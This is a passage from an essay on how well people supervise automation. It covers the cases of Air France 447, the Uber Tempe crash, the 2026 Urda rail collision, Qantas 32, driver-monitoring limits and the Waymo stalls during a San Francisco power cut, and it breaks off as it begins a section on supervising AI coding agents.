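For the first 45 seconds, the aircraft was still flying normally enough that the pilots needed to do very little. It would have kept flying if they had held the nose and engine thrust close to their cruise settings, and the speed readings came back within about a minute. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls climbed steeply to almost 38,000 feet, and the aircraft lost speed and stalled. To recover, he needed to lower the nose and keep it down.

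According to the 2012 final report on Air France Flight 447 by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, messages on the screens listed consequences of the failure, such as the loss of the autopilot, but none stated plainly that the airspeed was unreliable. A pair of bars that guide a pilot's steering disappeared and came back several times, and at times they guided the pilots to raise the nose. The aircraft measured the angle at which its wings met the air, which determines whether they stall, but the cockpit didn't display it. A loud synthetic voice repeated the word "stall" for 54 seconds.

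That warning then behaved in a way that could mislead anybody who was paying attention to it. The sensors that measure the wing's angle need a good flow of air, so the computers ignored them at very low speeds. In simplified form, the rule was

stall warning = wing angle above the limit and measured speed of at least 60 knots

As the stall deepened, the measured speed fell below 60 knots and the stall warning stopped. When the co-pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose above 60 knots and the warning started again. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose made things worse.

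Nobody knows whether the co-pilot reasoned this way. The reversal can't explain the crew's first mistakes, because the warning had sounded correctly for almost a minute before it stopped. The crew never acknowledged the warning aloud. The co-pilot extended the speed brakes and said the aircraft was going very fast, so he may have believed they were flying too fast. The BEA concluded that the crew never recognized the stall.

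The captain also reached the cockpit at an unlucky time, about three seconds before the stall warning fell silent. He found the engines at high power, the nose up, the altitude dropping by about 10,000 feet a minute and two colleagues who could not explain what was happening. Someone new to a problem can sometimes see what those absorbed in it have missed, as the supervisor at Three Mile Island perhaps did, but the BEA thought that once the stall was established, only an extremely determined crew with a good understanding of the situation might have recovered.

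The BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring a display of the wing's angle to the airflow, review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds, and require more training in manual flying at high altitude. Training may matter most, because the aircraft was easiest to save before it stalled, when the crew did not yet have to contend with a stall warning that was misleadingly silent. Casner's experiments suggest that the training would also have to include unexpected events.

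### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. An operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if the software made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video of the operator.

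| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and starts a one-second delay | Looking down |
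| About 1 | Delay continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Ends the delay, sounds an alert and begins to slow the car | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off because of the operator's steering | Turns the wheel |

The software detected Herzberg early enough, at a distance of about 110 metres, but failed to predict her path. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also had no provision for pedestrians who crossed the road away from a pedestrian crossing. At a normal walking pace she would have moved about 8 metres in those 5.6 seconds, so comparing her positions a second or two apart would have shown that she was heading into the car's lane.

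Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real, and the company relied on the operator to act if necessary. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, so the two systems would not interfere with each other.

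The alert came when the car was about 4 metres from Herzberg. That left 0.2 seconds, less than a tenth of the average takeover time in driving experiments. Even a warning at the start of the delay would have come too late for almost everyone.

Suppose instead that the car had warned the operator at 5.6 seconds. It was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, or 19.7 metres a second, and needed roughly 24 metres to stop under hard braking. The operator would have had to start braking within

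(110 − 24) / 19.7 ≈ 4.4 seconds

About nine in ten drivers would manage that, based on the skewed curve fitted earlier to takeover times. But if a car sounded an alert whenever it detected something it could not yet classify, the alerts would be constant and its operators would learn to ignore them. Better prediction would have been a more practical way to give an early warning.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the video showed the operator repeatedly looking down during the trip. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But even an operator who had seen Herzberg step into the lane might have waited for the car to brake, like the drivers in the Volvo experiment who watched the obstacle and still hit it.

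The NTSB also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel criticize "complacency" as a label, but here the NTSB had more than a label, since video shows when the operator looked down and for how long. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the footage.

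Automatic emergency braking, which needs no human intervention, looks like the best-supported correction. Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on, in 20 variations of how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that outcome, but the result is consistent with Bainbridge's rule for failures that develop within seconds. Uber later let the Volvo system work alongside its own, removed the delay and put a second person back in the car. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

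### The collision at Urda, 2026

On the high-speed railway between Madrid and Seville, a system called LZB monitors trains and can brake them automatically to prevent collisions. On 28 October 2026 it failed near Urda, in the Spanish province of Toledo, and the trains stopped. The automation had put them in a safe state, but a collision happened after people began to take them out of it. The investigation is still open, so any part of this account could change.

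*Spain’s latest deadly train crash puts human error and systemic failure* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says that controllers in Madrid became responsible for the safety of trains on 63 kilometres of line when the communications behind LZB failed. The authorities believe six trains were on that stretch. A controller cleared a train run by the state company Renfe to resume at normal speed. A train run by the private company Iryo was standing about 25 kilometres ahead. Its driver also tried to restart but could not override the automatic stop, and told the controller so.

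| Time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | LZB communications fail | News agency report |
| 8:36 | A controller tells the Renfe train to resume at normal speed | News agency report and the transport minister |
| 8:41 | A controller asks the Iryo driver to resume | Leaked recordings, at second hand |
| 8:48 | The Iryo driver reports that the train cannot restart | Leaked recordings, at second hand |
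| 8:53 | The Renfe train hits the Iryo train from behind | Official investigators |

The official investigation is led by AITAT, a new independent authority that replaced Spain's railway accident commission, CIAF. *La AITAT detalla el accidente de Urda en su primer informe* (Bustos, 2026) summarizes AITAT's first note, published a day after the crash. The Iryo train was standing at the entry signal of Urda station when another train struck it at an estimated 160 to 200 km/h. The two trains carried 538 people, of whom 69 died. AITAT stressed that the note contained no definitive conclusions and that the exact speed had to be obtained from the train's recorder. *Informe preliminar de la tragedia de Urda* (Rivero, Gómez and Arráez, 2026) reports that the investigators described a chain of faults, instructions and actions and had not ruled out any hypothesis.

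According to the published times, the crash came 17 minutes after the order. The Renfe train covered 25 kilometres in that time, which is an average of only 88 km/h if it left immediately. At 200 km/h, the trip would take seven and a half minutes. The train therefore either set off well after the order or ran slowly for much of the way. The recorder should show which, and the answer affects how long people had to notice that the train was moving and call its driver.

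Igea (2026), in *Why did the alarms at Atocha's control post not go off*, gives a stopping distance of at least 2 kilometres at 200 km/h, which a train covers in 36 seconds at full speed. If a warning call took about 20 seconds, somebody could still have prevented the collision until about a minute before it happened. A Chinese commentary, 斯凯 (2026), in *焦点｜西班牙高铁惨剧给AI时代的警示*, cites leaked recordings published by *El País* for the calls at 8:41 and 8:48. If those times are right, the controller had about four minutes to give an effective warning after learning that the train ahead was not moving. That should have been long enough for a radio call, provided the controller made the connection between the two trains.

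The biggest unknown is what the controllers could see. Transport Minister Óscar Puente said that a stop signal was still active when the Renfe train got its order, but this does not establish how the line appeared on the controllers' screens or whether any alarm sounded. Investigators have not publicly settled either point. Igea asks why no alarms went off and estimates that at least five people should have been monitoring the two trains, but the article relies partly on unnamed sources.

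Even if the estimate is right, five people may give much less protection than it seems. Suppose each of them would miss such a conflict one time in five. If they worked independently, all five would miss it only about once in 3,000 times:

0.2<sup>5</sup> = 0.00032

But people are not independent when they look at the same screens and assume the responsible colleague has checked. If a screen no longer showed where the standing train was, none of the five would have known.

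The controller's beliefs are also unknown. RTVE's *La Comisión de Accidentes Ferroviarios advirtió en 2025 de "carencias sistémicas"* (2026) reports that the person who gave the order exercised the right not to testify. If a controller did ask the Iryo driver to resume at 8:41, the controller may have expected both trains to be moving, but nothing official supports that guess so far.

Puente called the order "inexplicable" and erroneous but, according to Igea, also said it could not be attributed to one individual. Costoya (2026) reports in *El sistema de señalización falló minutos antes del choque mortal de trenes* that the transport ministry said the control centre had allowed normal running against railway rules. The controllers' union told the Associated Press that its members had too much work and that the safety system failed regularly. All of these parties have an interest in where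 the blame falls. A controller can break a rule because the job has become too much for one person, so their accounts are compatible.

The driver of a different train that morning refused an incorrect instruction to run at normal speed, according to Sáiz-Pardo (2026) in *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track*. This driver presumably knew the rule for running without LZB and noticed that the order conflicted with it. So a driver could catch the error, but a safety system that depends on drivers contradicting the control centre will sometimes fail.

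CIAF, Spain's rail accident investigator, had warned about this kind of dependence before the crash. El Español's *La CIAF exigió en 2024 reforzar el sistema y los protocolos* (2026) reports that in 2024, after a similar incident, CIAF called the controllers' role a barrier that was liable to fail and asked for technical safeguards. In 2025, according to RTVE, it warned of systemic shortcomings in communications with trains. In July 2026, after another incident, it asked Adif, which manages the tracks, to review its procedures. Diario de Navarra's *La CIAF exigió sin éxito a Adif en julio que revisara* (2026) reports that CIAF wrote at the time that protection against certain collisions depended completely on the human factor.

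AITAT is now investigating possible failures in five safety barriers as well as the controller's order, according to Diario de Navarra's *La investigación pone el foco en los fallos de 5 barreras* (2026). On 7 November, AITAT recommended three provisional measures before completing its final report, according to Bachiller's *La investigación del accidente de Urda recomienda tres medidas provisionales* (2026). Under one of them, described in Crónica Central's roundup of press coverage, *La investigación del accidente de Urda recomienda implantar la marcha* (2026), trains should run "on sight" until Adif revises its procedures for LZB faults. This means travelling at about 40 km/h, slowly enough for the driver to stop short of anything visible ahead.

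Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so if a train needs 2,000 metres to stop from 200 km/h, at 40 km/h it needs roughly

2,000 × (40 / 200)<sup>2</sup> = 80 metres

A driver can usually see that far, so the train no longer depends on anyone in Madrid knowing where the other trains are. However, crossing the affected 63 kilometres would take about 95 minutes at 40 km/h, compared with 19 minutes at 200 km/h, so controllers who apply the rule must accept long queues of trains.

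On 2 December, El Español's *La AITAT despliega a técnicos aéreos y marítimos en Urda* (2026) reported that AITAT had sent aviation and maritime specialists to the site because its railway branch was still short of staff. The line had no reopening date.

### Qantas 32, a recovery

On 4 November 2010 an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart about four minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments tore through the wing and cut fuel lines, hydraulic pipes and hundreds of wires. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later counted 43 fault messages in the first minute. None of the 469 people on board was injured.

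The aircraft's monitoring system ranked the messages and showed a procedure for each. The five pilots in the cockpit took about 50 minutes to work through them while the aircraft circled near the airport, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2013 final report. Reising and his colleagues measured 49 seconds per alarm in control room upsets. At that rate, 43 messages would have taken 35 minutes, so the pilots, who had time to be thorough, were not working at an extraordinary pace.

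The crew did not follow every instruction. When the system called for moving fuel between tanks, they held back because they could not be sure the damaged pipes would hold. De Crespigny has said that he stopped trying to track every failure and began asking what still worked. That list was much shorter and bore directly on whether the aircraft could land.

One pilot went into the cabin to look at the wing through a window. An off-duty Qantas pilot among the passengers pointed out the most useful overview of the damage, a tail-camera view on the seat-back screens that seemed to show fluid leaking from the left wing.

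Before landing, the crew calculated that the aircraft could stop with about 100 metres of runway to spare and tested how it handled at low speed. It landed an hour and three quarters after the failure and stopped roughly 150 metres from the end of the runway.

The Qantas crew were skilled, but they also had advantages that the crew of Air France 447 lacked. The aircraft still flew steadily, and a loud bang left no doubt that something serious had happened. Two extra captains, one assessing the flight and the other supervising the assessment, could share the work. Time was not enough by itself, since the operators at Three Mile Island had even longer than the Qantas crew and still made mistakes. Perhaps the clearest difference is that the Qantas pilots repeatedly checked the computer's reports against something else, such as the view from a window or the feel of the controls.

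### Hindsight

To the operators at Three Mile Island, the hot pipe was one of many odd readings, and one they had seen every day for weeks. It looks like an obvious clue to readers of the accident report because they know from the first page that the valve was open.

Knowing how a case ended also affects how experts judge the people involved. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which patients had been harmed. The reviewers read the same accounts of the treatment, but some were told the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate by 31 percentage points. Accident investigators are trained to guard against this bias, but they nearly always know the outcome, and after 69 deaths it is hard to judge an order as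 they would have if the line had been clear.

Investigators can use a simulator to partly check a judgment made in hindsight. In January 2009 a US Airways flight lost both engines to birds shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport, and its captain landed on the Hudson River. The NTSB later had pilots try to return to an airport in a simulator. Some reached a runway if they turned back immediately after the bird strike, but they already knew what had happened and what they were going to do. When the investigators added 35 seconds for recognizing the problem and deciding how to respond, the attempt failed. Without that delay, landing on the river might have looked like a mistake.

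The same check would be useful at Urda. Investigators could show other controllers the screens as they were at 8:36, with the same workload and without telling them the outcome, and count how many give the same order. If many do, replacing one controller will achieve little. If few do, that would suggest the cause was specific to that person or that morning, though controllers who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual.

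### The successes that nobody investigates

Accident reports contain only the cases in which nobody intervened successfully. Suppose an investigator has 20 reports of operators who failed to stop a tank from overflowing. Those reports would be the same whether operators in the same plants stopped another 80 overflows, and so failed one time in five, or another 20,000, and so failed about one time in 1,000.

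Successful interventions preceded some of these accidents. In September 1977, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators also cut back the injected water because the pressurizer level was rising, but they worked out what was wrong and stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% power, which made their delay much less dangerous. The event could have taught the operators at Three Mile Island to avoid the same mistake 18 months before their accident. An engineer at the company that built both reactors proposed clearer instructions, but they did not reach the operators in time.

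The BEA studied 13 earlier flights on which long-range Airbuses lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. All of them continued safely, although the stall warning sounded on nine. Including Air France 447, crews recovered in 13 of 14 events. The sample can't establish how often crews recover, because the BEA could study only reported flights with surviving records, and crews may not report an event that lasts half a minute and ends well. It does show that crews could recover from the failure with the same misleading equipment.

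Such cases limit what an accident can prove. One accident is enough to establish that a failure is possible, as Air France 447 did when three trained pilots failed to notice a stall. An accident can also expose a specific defect, such as a stall warning that stops sounding in a deep stall, and engineers can fix it without knowing how often it has misled pilots. But designers can't learn from the four accidents whether people usually regain control in time, or whether removing people from control would prevent more deaths than it caused.

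To estimate that, researchers need records of ordinary operation. A working group of American regulators, airlines and manufacturers examined such records for airline pilots, including reports from observers who sit in the cockpit on normal flights. It concluded in 2013 that pilots frequently deal with equipment malfunctions and other risks before these become serious, and that aviation relies on them to do so. Those interventions rarely get more than a line in a logbook, and the driver who refused the order near Urda probably became news only because the other train crashed.

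## Cars and driverless taxis in everyday service

Cars produce many such records, but the best-known takeover times come from paid test drivers rather than ordinary motorists. These drivers sit behind the wheel of self-driving cars on public roads and take over from the software when necessary. Favarò and colleagues (2019) reported 1,143 of these takeovers from four manufacturers, whose average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall mean of 1.14 seconds from the same data, less than half the 2.72 seconds in published experiments.

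The overall mean is close to the lowest of the four, so the fast manufacturers must have supplied most of the cases. Even if the other three all averaged 0.83 seconds, the slowest can't have supplied more than

(1.14 − 0.83) / (3.10 − 0.83) ≈ 14%

Test drivers have good reason to respond quickly. Watching the car is their job, they know the software is unfinished, and they may take over often enough to stay in practice. A commuter whose car has steered itself home 200 times without trouble has none of these advantages. The records, like the experimental averages, also leave out anyone who never responded. The Tempe crash showed that even a paid operator can stop watching.

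### What drivers do when the car steers

Most people who use driving automation have a level 2 car, which steers and controls its speed while they supervise. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements* (2022) summarizes several studies that recorded people on everyday trips. In one, by Morando and colleagues, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with Tesla's Autopilot than when driving manually. The difference was largest for glances down and towards the middle of the dashboard, where the touchscreen is.

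Drivers also pay less attention as they get used to the system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, lent people a Volvo with a level 2 system for four weeks. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, these drivers showed signs of inattention over twice as often by the end of the four weeks as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

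*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with 29 other volunteers in three groups. One group didn't become less attentive over the month, but only because its members were inattentive from the beginning. They were distracted more than 30% of the time they used the system, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

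Some of this distraction may be sensible. AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* describes a study of six to eight weeks in which people used level 2 automation more than 70% of the time, but less when driving was demanding. If drivers switch the system on mainly on easy stretches of road, they would probably look away more there anyway. This selective use can't fully explain why warnings and secondary tasks increased over the weeks, since people used the automation about as much at the end as at the beginning.

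What drivers are told about a system also affects how they use it. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, gave 96 drivers training that either matched or misstated how well their car could steer. On public roads, drivers whose training had raised their expectations took their hands off the wheel more, regardless of the car's actual ability. All groups watched the road and held the wheel more after a staged failure on a test track, but owners of reliable cars rarely experience such a failure.

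### What driver monitoring achieves

Car makers try to keep drivers attentive with sensors and reminders. In another IIHS study, 14 people new to Autopilot drove over 12,000 miles with it and triggered 3,858 warnings, according to Fast Company Middle East. That is about one warning every three miles. Drivers responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, which mostly prevented a stronger warning. These quick responses show that drivers had learned how to stop the reminders, but not that they were paying attention.

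A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is a stricter check, but brief glances at the road can be enough to prevent a warning. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-E cars with such cameras. Both cars were using BlueCruise, a level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain motorways. The camera system issued a warning after the driver had looked away for five seconds, but a glance at the road of only 0.2 seconds restarted the clock. A driver could therefore repeatedly look at a screen for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2, spending 96% of the trip looking away without a warning.

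The driver in the first crash came fairly close to this. On 24 February 2024 he was travelling at about 75 miles an hour in San Antonio, Texas, following directions on the car's screen to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in his lane, on a straight, lit stretch where he could have seen it for about 12 seconds. Twenty-nine seconds before the crash, and again at 8 seconds, the system warned him to look at the road. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system rated him as attentive throughout those five seconds. Neither he nor the car braked, and the Honda's driver died.

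Hard braking from 75 miles an hour takes about 70 metres, so he could still have stopped in time if he had braked within about six seconds of the second warning. But the car had not identified the Honda as a hazard. The warning was only about where he was looking, and he could clear it by looking up briefly.

A week later, in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars at about 72 miles an hour in a work zone with a limit of 45, killing two people. The camera system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash, but an image from the same camera showed her holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators tested the system with someone looking at a phone in that position, it consistently classified the person as looking at the road. The NTSB also estimated that the driver's blood alcohol was roughly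 twice the legal limit.

Her speed removed much of the time she would have needed. The road's curve and crest allowed a view of about 160 metres. With hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, a driver would have had to react within

at 71 mph: (160 − 63) / 31.7 ≈ 3.1 seconds

at 45 mph: (160 − 25) / 20.1 ≈ 6.7 seconds

A car ahead swerved around the stopped vehicles at the last moment and may have hidden them for part of that time, so the real margins could have been smaller.

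The cars' behaviour in both crashes resulted from a design decision. Above 65 miles an hour, Ford's cruise control ignores vehicles it has only detected standing still, because it might otherwise brake for signs and bridges. The owner's manual doesn't mention this. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation to recognize a stationary car reliably in such conditions. According to KTVZ, Ford later pointed out that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because a system can work as intended and still depend on a driver who isn't watching.

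Stricter monitoring already exists. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, requires more of cars that want its top rating.

| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous look away before a warning | 5 s | 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Warning after 10 s in total within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
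| Phone held high on the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a system that met these criteria would have warned him more often. It is less certain that he would have put the navigation aside, because he had already gone back to it after two warnings. The NTSB wants American regulators to require monitoring that adds up short glances and recognizes phones. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026.

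Another approach, used in some level 2 cars, is to let drivers adjust their position in the lane without switching the system off. In a survey described in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The survey did not observe their driving. BlueCruise also allows this kind of shared steering, but neither driver was using it.

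### Ten seconds to respond

Level 3 cars let the driver look away, so their designers can't count on the driver noticing anything without a warning. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the international rules for such cars on motorways. It came into force in 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which later amendments raised to 130 km/h. The car must handle everything while the system is on, including failures and obstacles. When it needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand", the regulation's name for a takeover request.

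| Time after the demand | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Show a visual signal with a sound or vibration, stop any film or game on its own screens, and keep driving |
| By 4 s | Make the warning stronger and add a vibration or a jolt |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin to stop if the driver has not responded, with hazard lights on |

The car normally slows by no more than 4 metres per second squared as it stops. From 130 km/h (36 metres a second) this takes 9 seconds, so an unanswered demand leads to a standstill after about 19 seconds at the earliest. By then the car has covered

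(36 × 10) + 36<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 4) ≈ 520 metres

If the car knows about an event in advance, such as the motorway exit where the system must switch off, it must issue the demand early enough for the whole sequence to finish before the event. If the event is unexpected, such as roadworks, the car issues the demand as soon as it detects the problem, and must brake for a blocked lane itself if the driver is slow to respond.

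Ten seconds is long compared with measured takeover times. On the skewed curve fitted earlier to the experiments, about 15% of drivers would not yet have acted after 4 seconds, when the warning grows stronger, and about one in 600 would not have acted after 10 seconds. Ten seconds leaves less margin for understanding the situation, since drivers in the simulator needed at least 8 seconds to anticipate hidden hazards properly.

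The regulation partly allows for this difference. After a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car also detects that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking mainly at the road or mirrors. Most of the drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiment would have passed that test. However, the car had not warned them about the obstacle, whereas a transition demand clearly tells drivers to take over.

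The car must also check that somebody is available to respond. It must have detected at least two kinds of sign, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and after at most 15 more seconds it issues a transition demand. If a driver falls asleep and the manufacturer uses all the time allowed, the car may continue for 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds before it begins to stop. This delay is acceptable only because the car can still drive safely during that time.

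Stopping can also be dangerous. All three people who died in San Antonio and Philadelphia were in or beside cars that had stopped in a motorway lane. The regulation therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the stop, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. After a severe failure, the car might still stop in its own lane, and it is allowed to begin stopping without waiting 10 seconds.

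The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation, but few cars have the system it covers. Honda leased about 100 in Japan from 2021, and Mercedes-Benz and BMW later sold level 3 systems in Germany, which probably has most of the cars now on the road. *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from Britain's approval body, the Vehicle Certification Agency, explains the system to buyers and covers which vehicles are listed for use there. With so few cars, there is little evidence on how ordinary owners respond to a real transition demand.

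### A distant person who answers questions

Nobody in the United States could buy a fully autonomous car as of March 2026, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, but people in several cities can ride in one. The largest operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its taxis have nobody at the wheel to take over within seconds. When the software can't determine how to proceed, it sends a question to a "fleet response" agent, who may be far away. The software still controls the steering and brakes, and it takes the answer into account when deciding what to do.

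This removes the hardest part of a takeover, because the agent doesn't need to steer through traffic after a sudden interruption. The agent can answer a narrow question, such as whether a traffic light is really out, from a picture within seconds, and the car can slow down or stop while it waits. But this works only if the software detects that it needs help. If the Tempe car had relied on remote assistance, nothing would have triggered a request until it was too late, because the software predicted a clear path until the last 1.5 seconds.

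The time condition must also include the wait for an agent, which doesn't arise when the person intervening is in the car. This wait is normally short because few taxis need help at the same moment, but on 20 December 2025 many did.

### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco that Saturday. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's software was designed to treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but it sometimes also sent a request for an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks out of caution in the early days of its service,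 and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

This time the cars sent many requests at once. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals successfully, but that a backlog of requests delayed some answers and added to the congestion. The company eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in groups.

*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), summarizes a March 2026 hearing at which city officials gave a fuller account of the consequences. More than 1,500 taxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, though some may have been counted more than once. People had to go and retrieve cars at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.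 Emergency workers who contacted Waymo also had to wait, in one case for almost an hour.

Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many agents it has per car, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 taxis share ten agents, each taxi asks for help once every two hours on a normal day, and each answer takes half a minute. About eight requests then arrive each minute, which keeps about four agents busy. If the requests are independent, more than ten taxis need help at once less than 1% of the time, so ten agents seem to be enough for a normal day.

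Then the lights go out, and each taxi needs an answer after every ten minutes of driving. The 1,000 taxis send 100 requests a minute, but ten agents can answer only 20. Stuck taxis accumulate until just 200 are still moving, because 200 taxis that ask every ten minutes send exactly 20 requests a minute. The other 800 stand still, and each waits about

800 / 20 = 40 minutes

More than 300 taxis would be stuck within the first five minutes. Here is how some changes would affect the result.

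| During the power cut | Taxis standing still | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents | 800 | 40 minutes |
| Ten agents, but each answer takes a full minute | 900 | 90 minutes |
| Twenty agents | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Fifty agents | About 50 | Seconds |
| Ten agents, and taxis ask only once an hour | About 10 | Seconds |

Doubling the staff helps less than expected, because taxis that get moving again soon send another request. Reducing how often taxis send requests works as well as hiring 40 more agents, and Waymo took roughly this second approach. It began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively", and told the hearing that it had also set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first. The drawback is that any check Waymo removes might have caught a mistake.

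Agents may also take longer to answer in a traffic jam. Stanford CIS points out that some of the taxis were blocking each other, so an agent might have had to move one car before another could go. That is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. An agent who sees only one car's cameras can handle that car's request correctly without learning that 20 more are behind it. Somebody also needs an overview display of the fleet, much as the operators at Milford Haven needed one of the refinery.

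Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025). The distinction seems right, because stopping to ask for help is a reasonable safe state for one taxi on a quiet street, but not for hundreds on streets that ambulances need. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants regulators to set rules for remote operations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A useful rule would require companies to show how long their cars wait when a whole district loses power or its phone network.

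### Crashes without mileage, and rescues without reports

Since 2021 American manufacturers have had to report serious crashes if a level 2 system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the total, and Ford 35. The database doesn't include how far people drove with each system, so these figures don't show that Teslas are more dangerous. For example, if one make had 2,400 crashes in 6 billion miles of automated driving and another had 35 in 50 million miles, the second would have far fewer crashes but a higher crash rate, 0.7 per million miles compared with 0.4.

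Manufacturers also differ in how they find out about crashes. Tesla's cars notified the company automatically in 83% of the crashes it reported. Without those notifications, it would have reported about 415, plus any of the others it learned of another way. Ford's data programmes weren't meant to detect crashes. The company learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB contacted it. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes.

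A report that a system was in use within 30 seconds of a crash also doesn't show whether the driver intervened late, intervened badly or did nothing. Event recorders could help, and the European Union requires them to store the state of a car's safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The American rules don't require this for automation, and in 2025 the regulator dropped a plan to consider such a requirement.

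A fairer comparison is between cars with a level 2 system and the same or similar models without one. The NTSB describes a 2024 IIHS study that made this comparison for Nissan and BMW models from 2013 to 2019. Cars with level 2 systems did not crash less often than cars that had only warnings and automatic emergency braking. This suggests that steering assistance brought no clear overall gain in safety, though it may have prevented some crashes. These cars are now old, and newer systems may do better or worse.

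Like accident reports, these sources leave out most of the times a driver stepped in and no crash followed, as when a Chevrolet changed lanes just in time to avoid the stopped Honda in San Antonio. To learn how often supervising drivers succeed, manufacturers would have to record the miles driven and every sharp braking or steering input that overrides the automation, then work out what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened.

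## People supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes actions with software tools, for example by editing files, running programs or sending email. Software companies can log every time a person approves an agent's action, rejects one or interrupts the work, a kind of record that car makers mostly lack. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer describes what they want, and the agent writes and tests the software while the developer does something else, often supervising other agents.

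This is supervisory control much as Sheridan and Hennessy described it, but the supervisor's screen looks very different from a control room's.

### What the supervisor sees

Before starting a task, an agent often writes a plan for the person to approve. While working, it logs its actions and explains why it took them. It may also stop at an approval prompt, which shows a single action, such as a command to delete a folder, for the person to accept or reject. When it finishes, it writes a summary.

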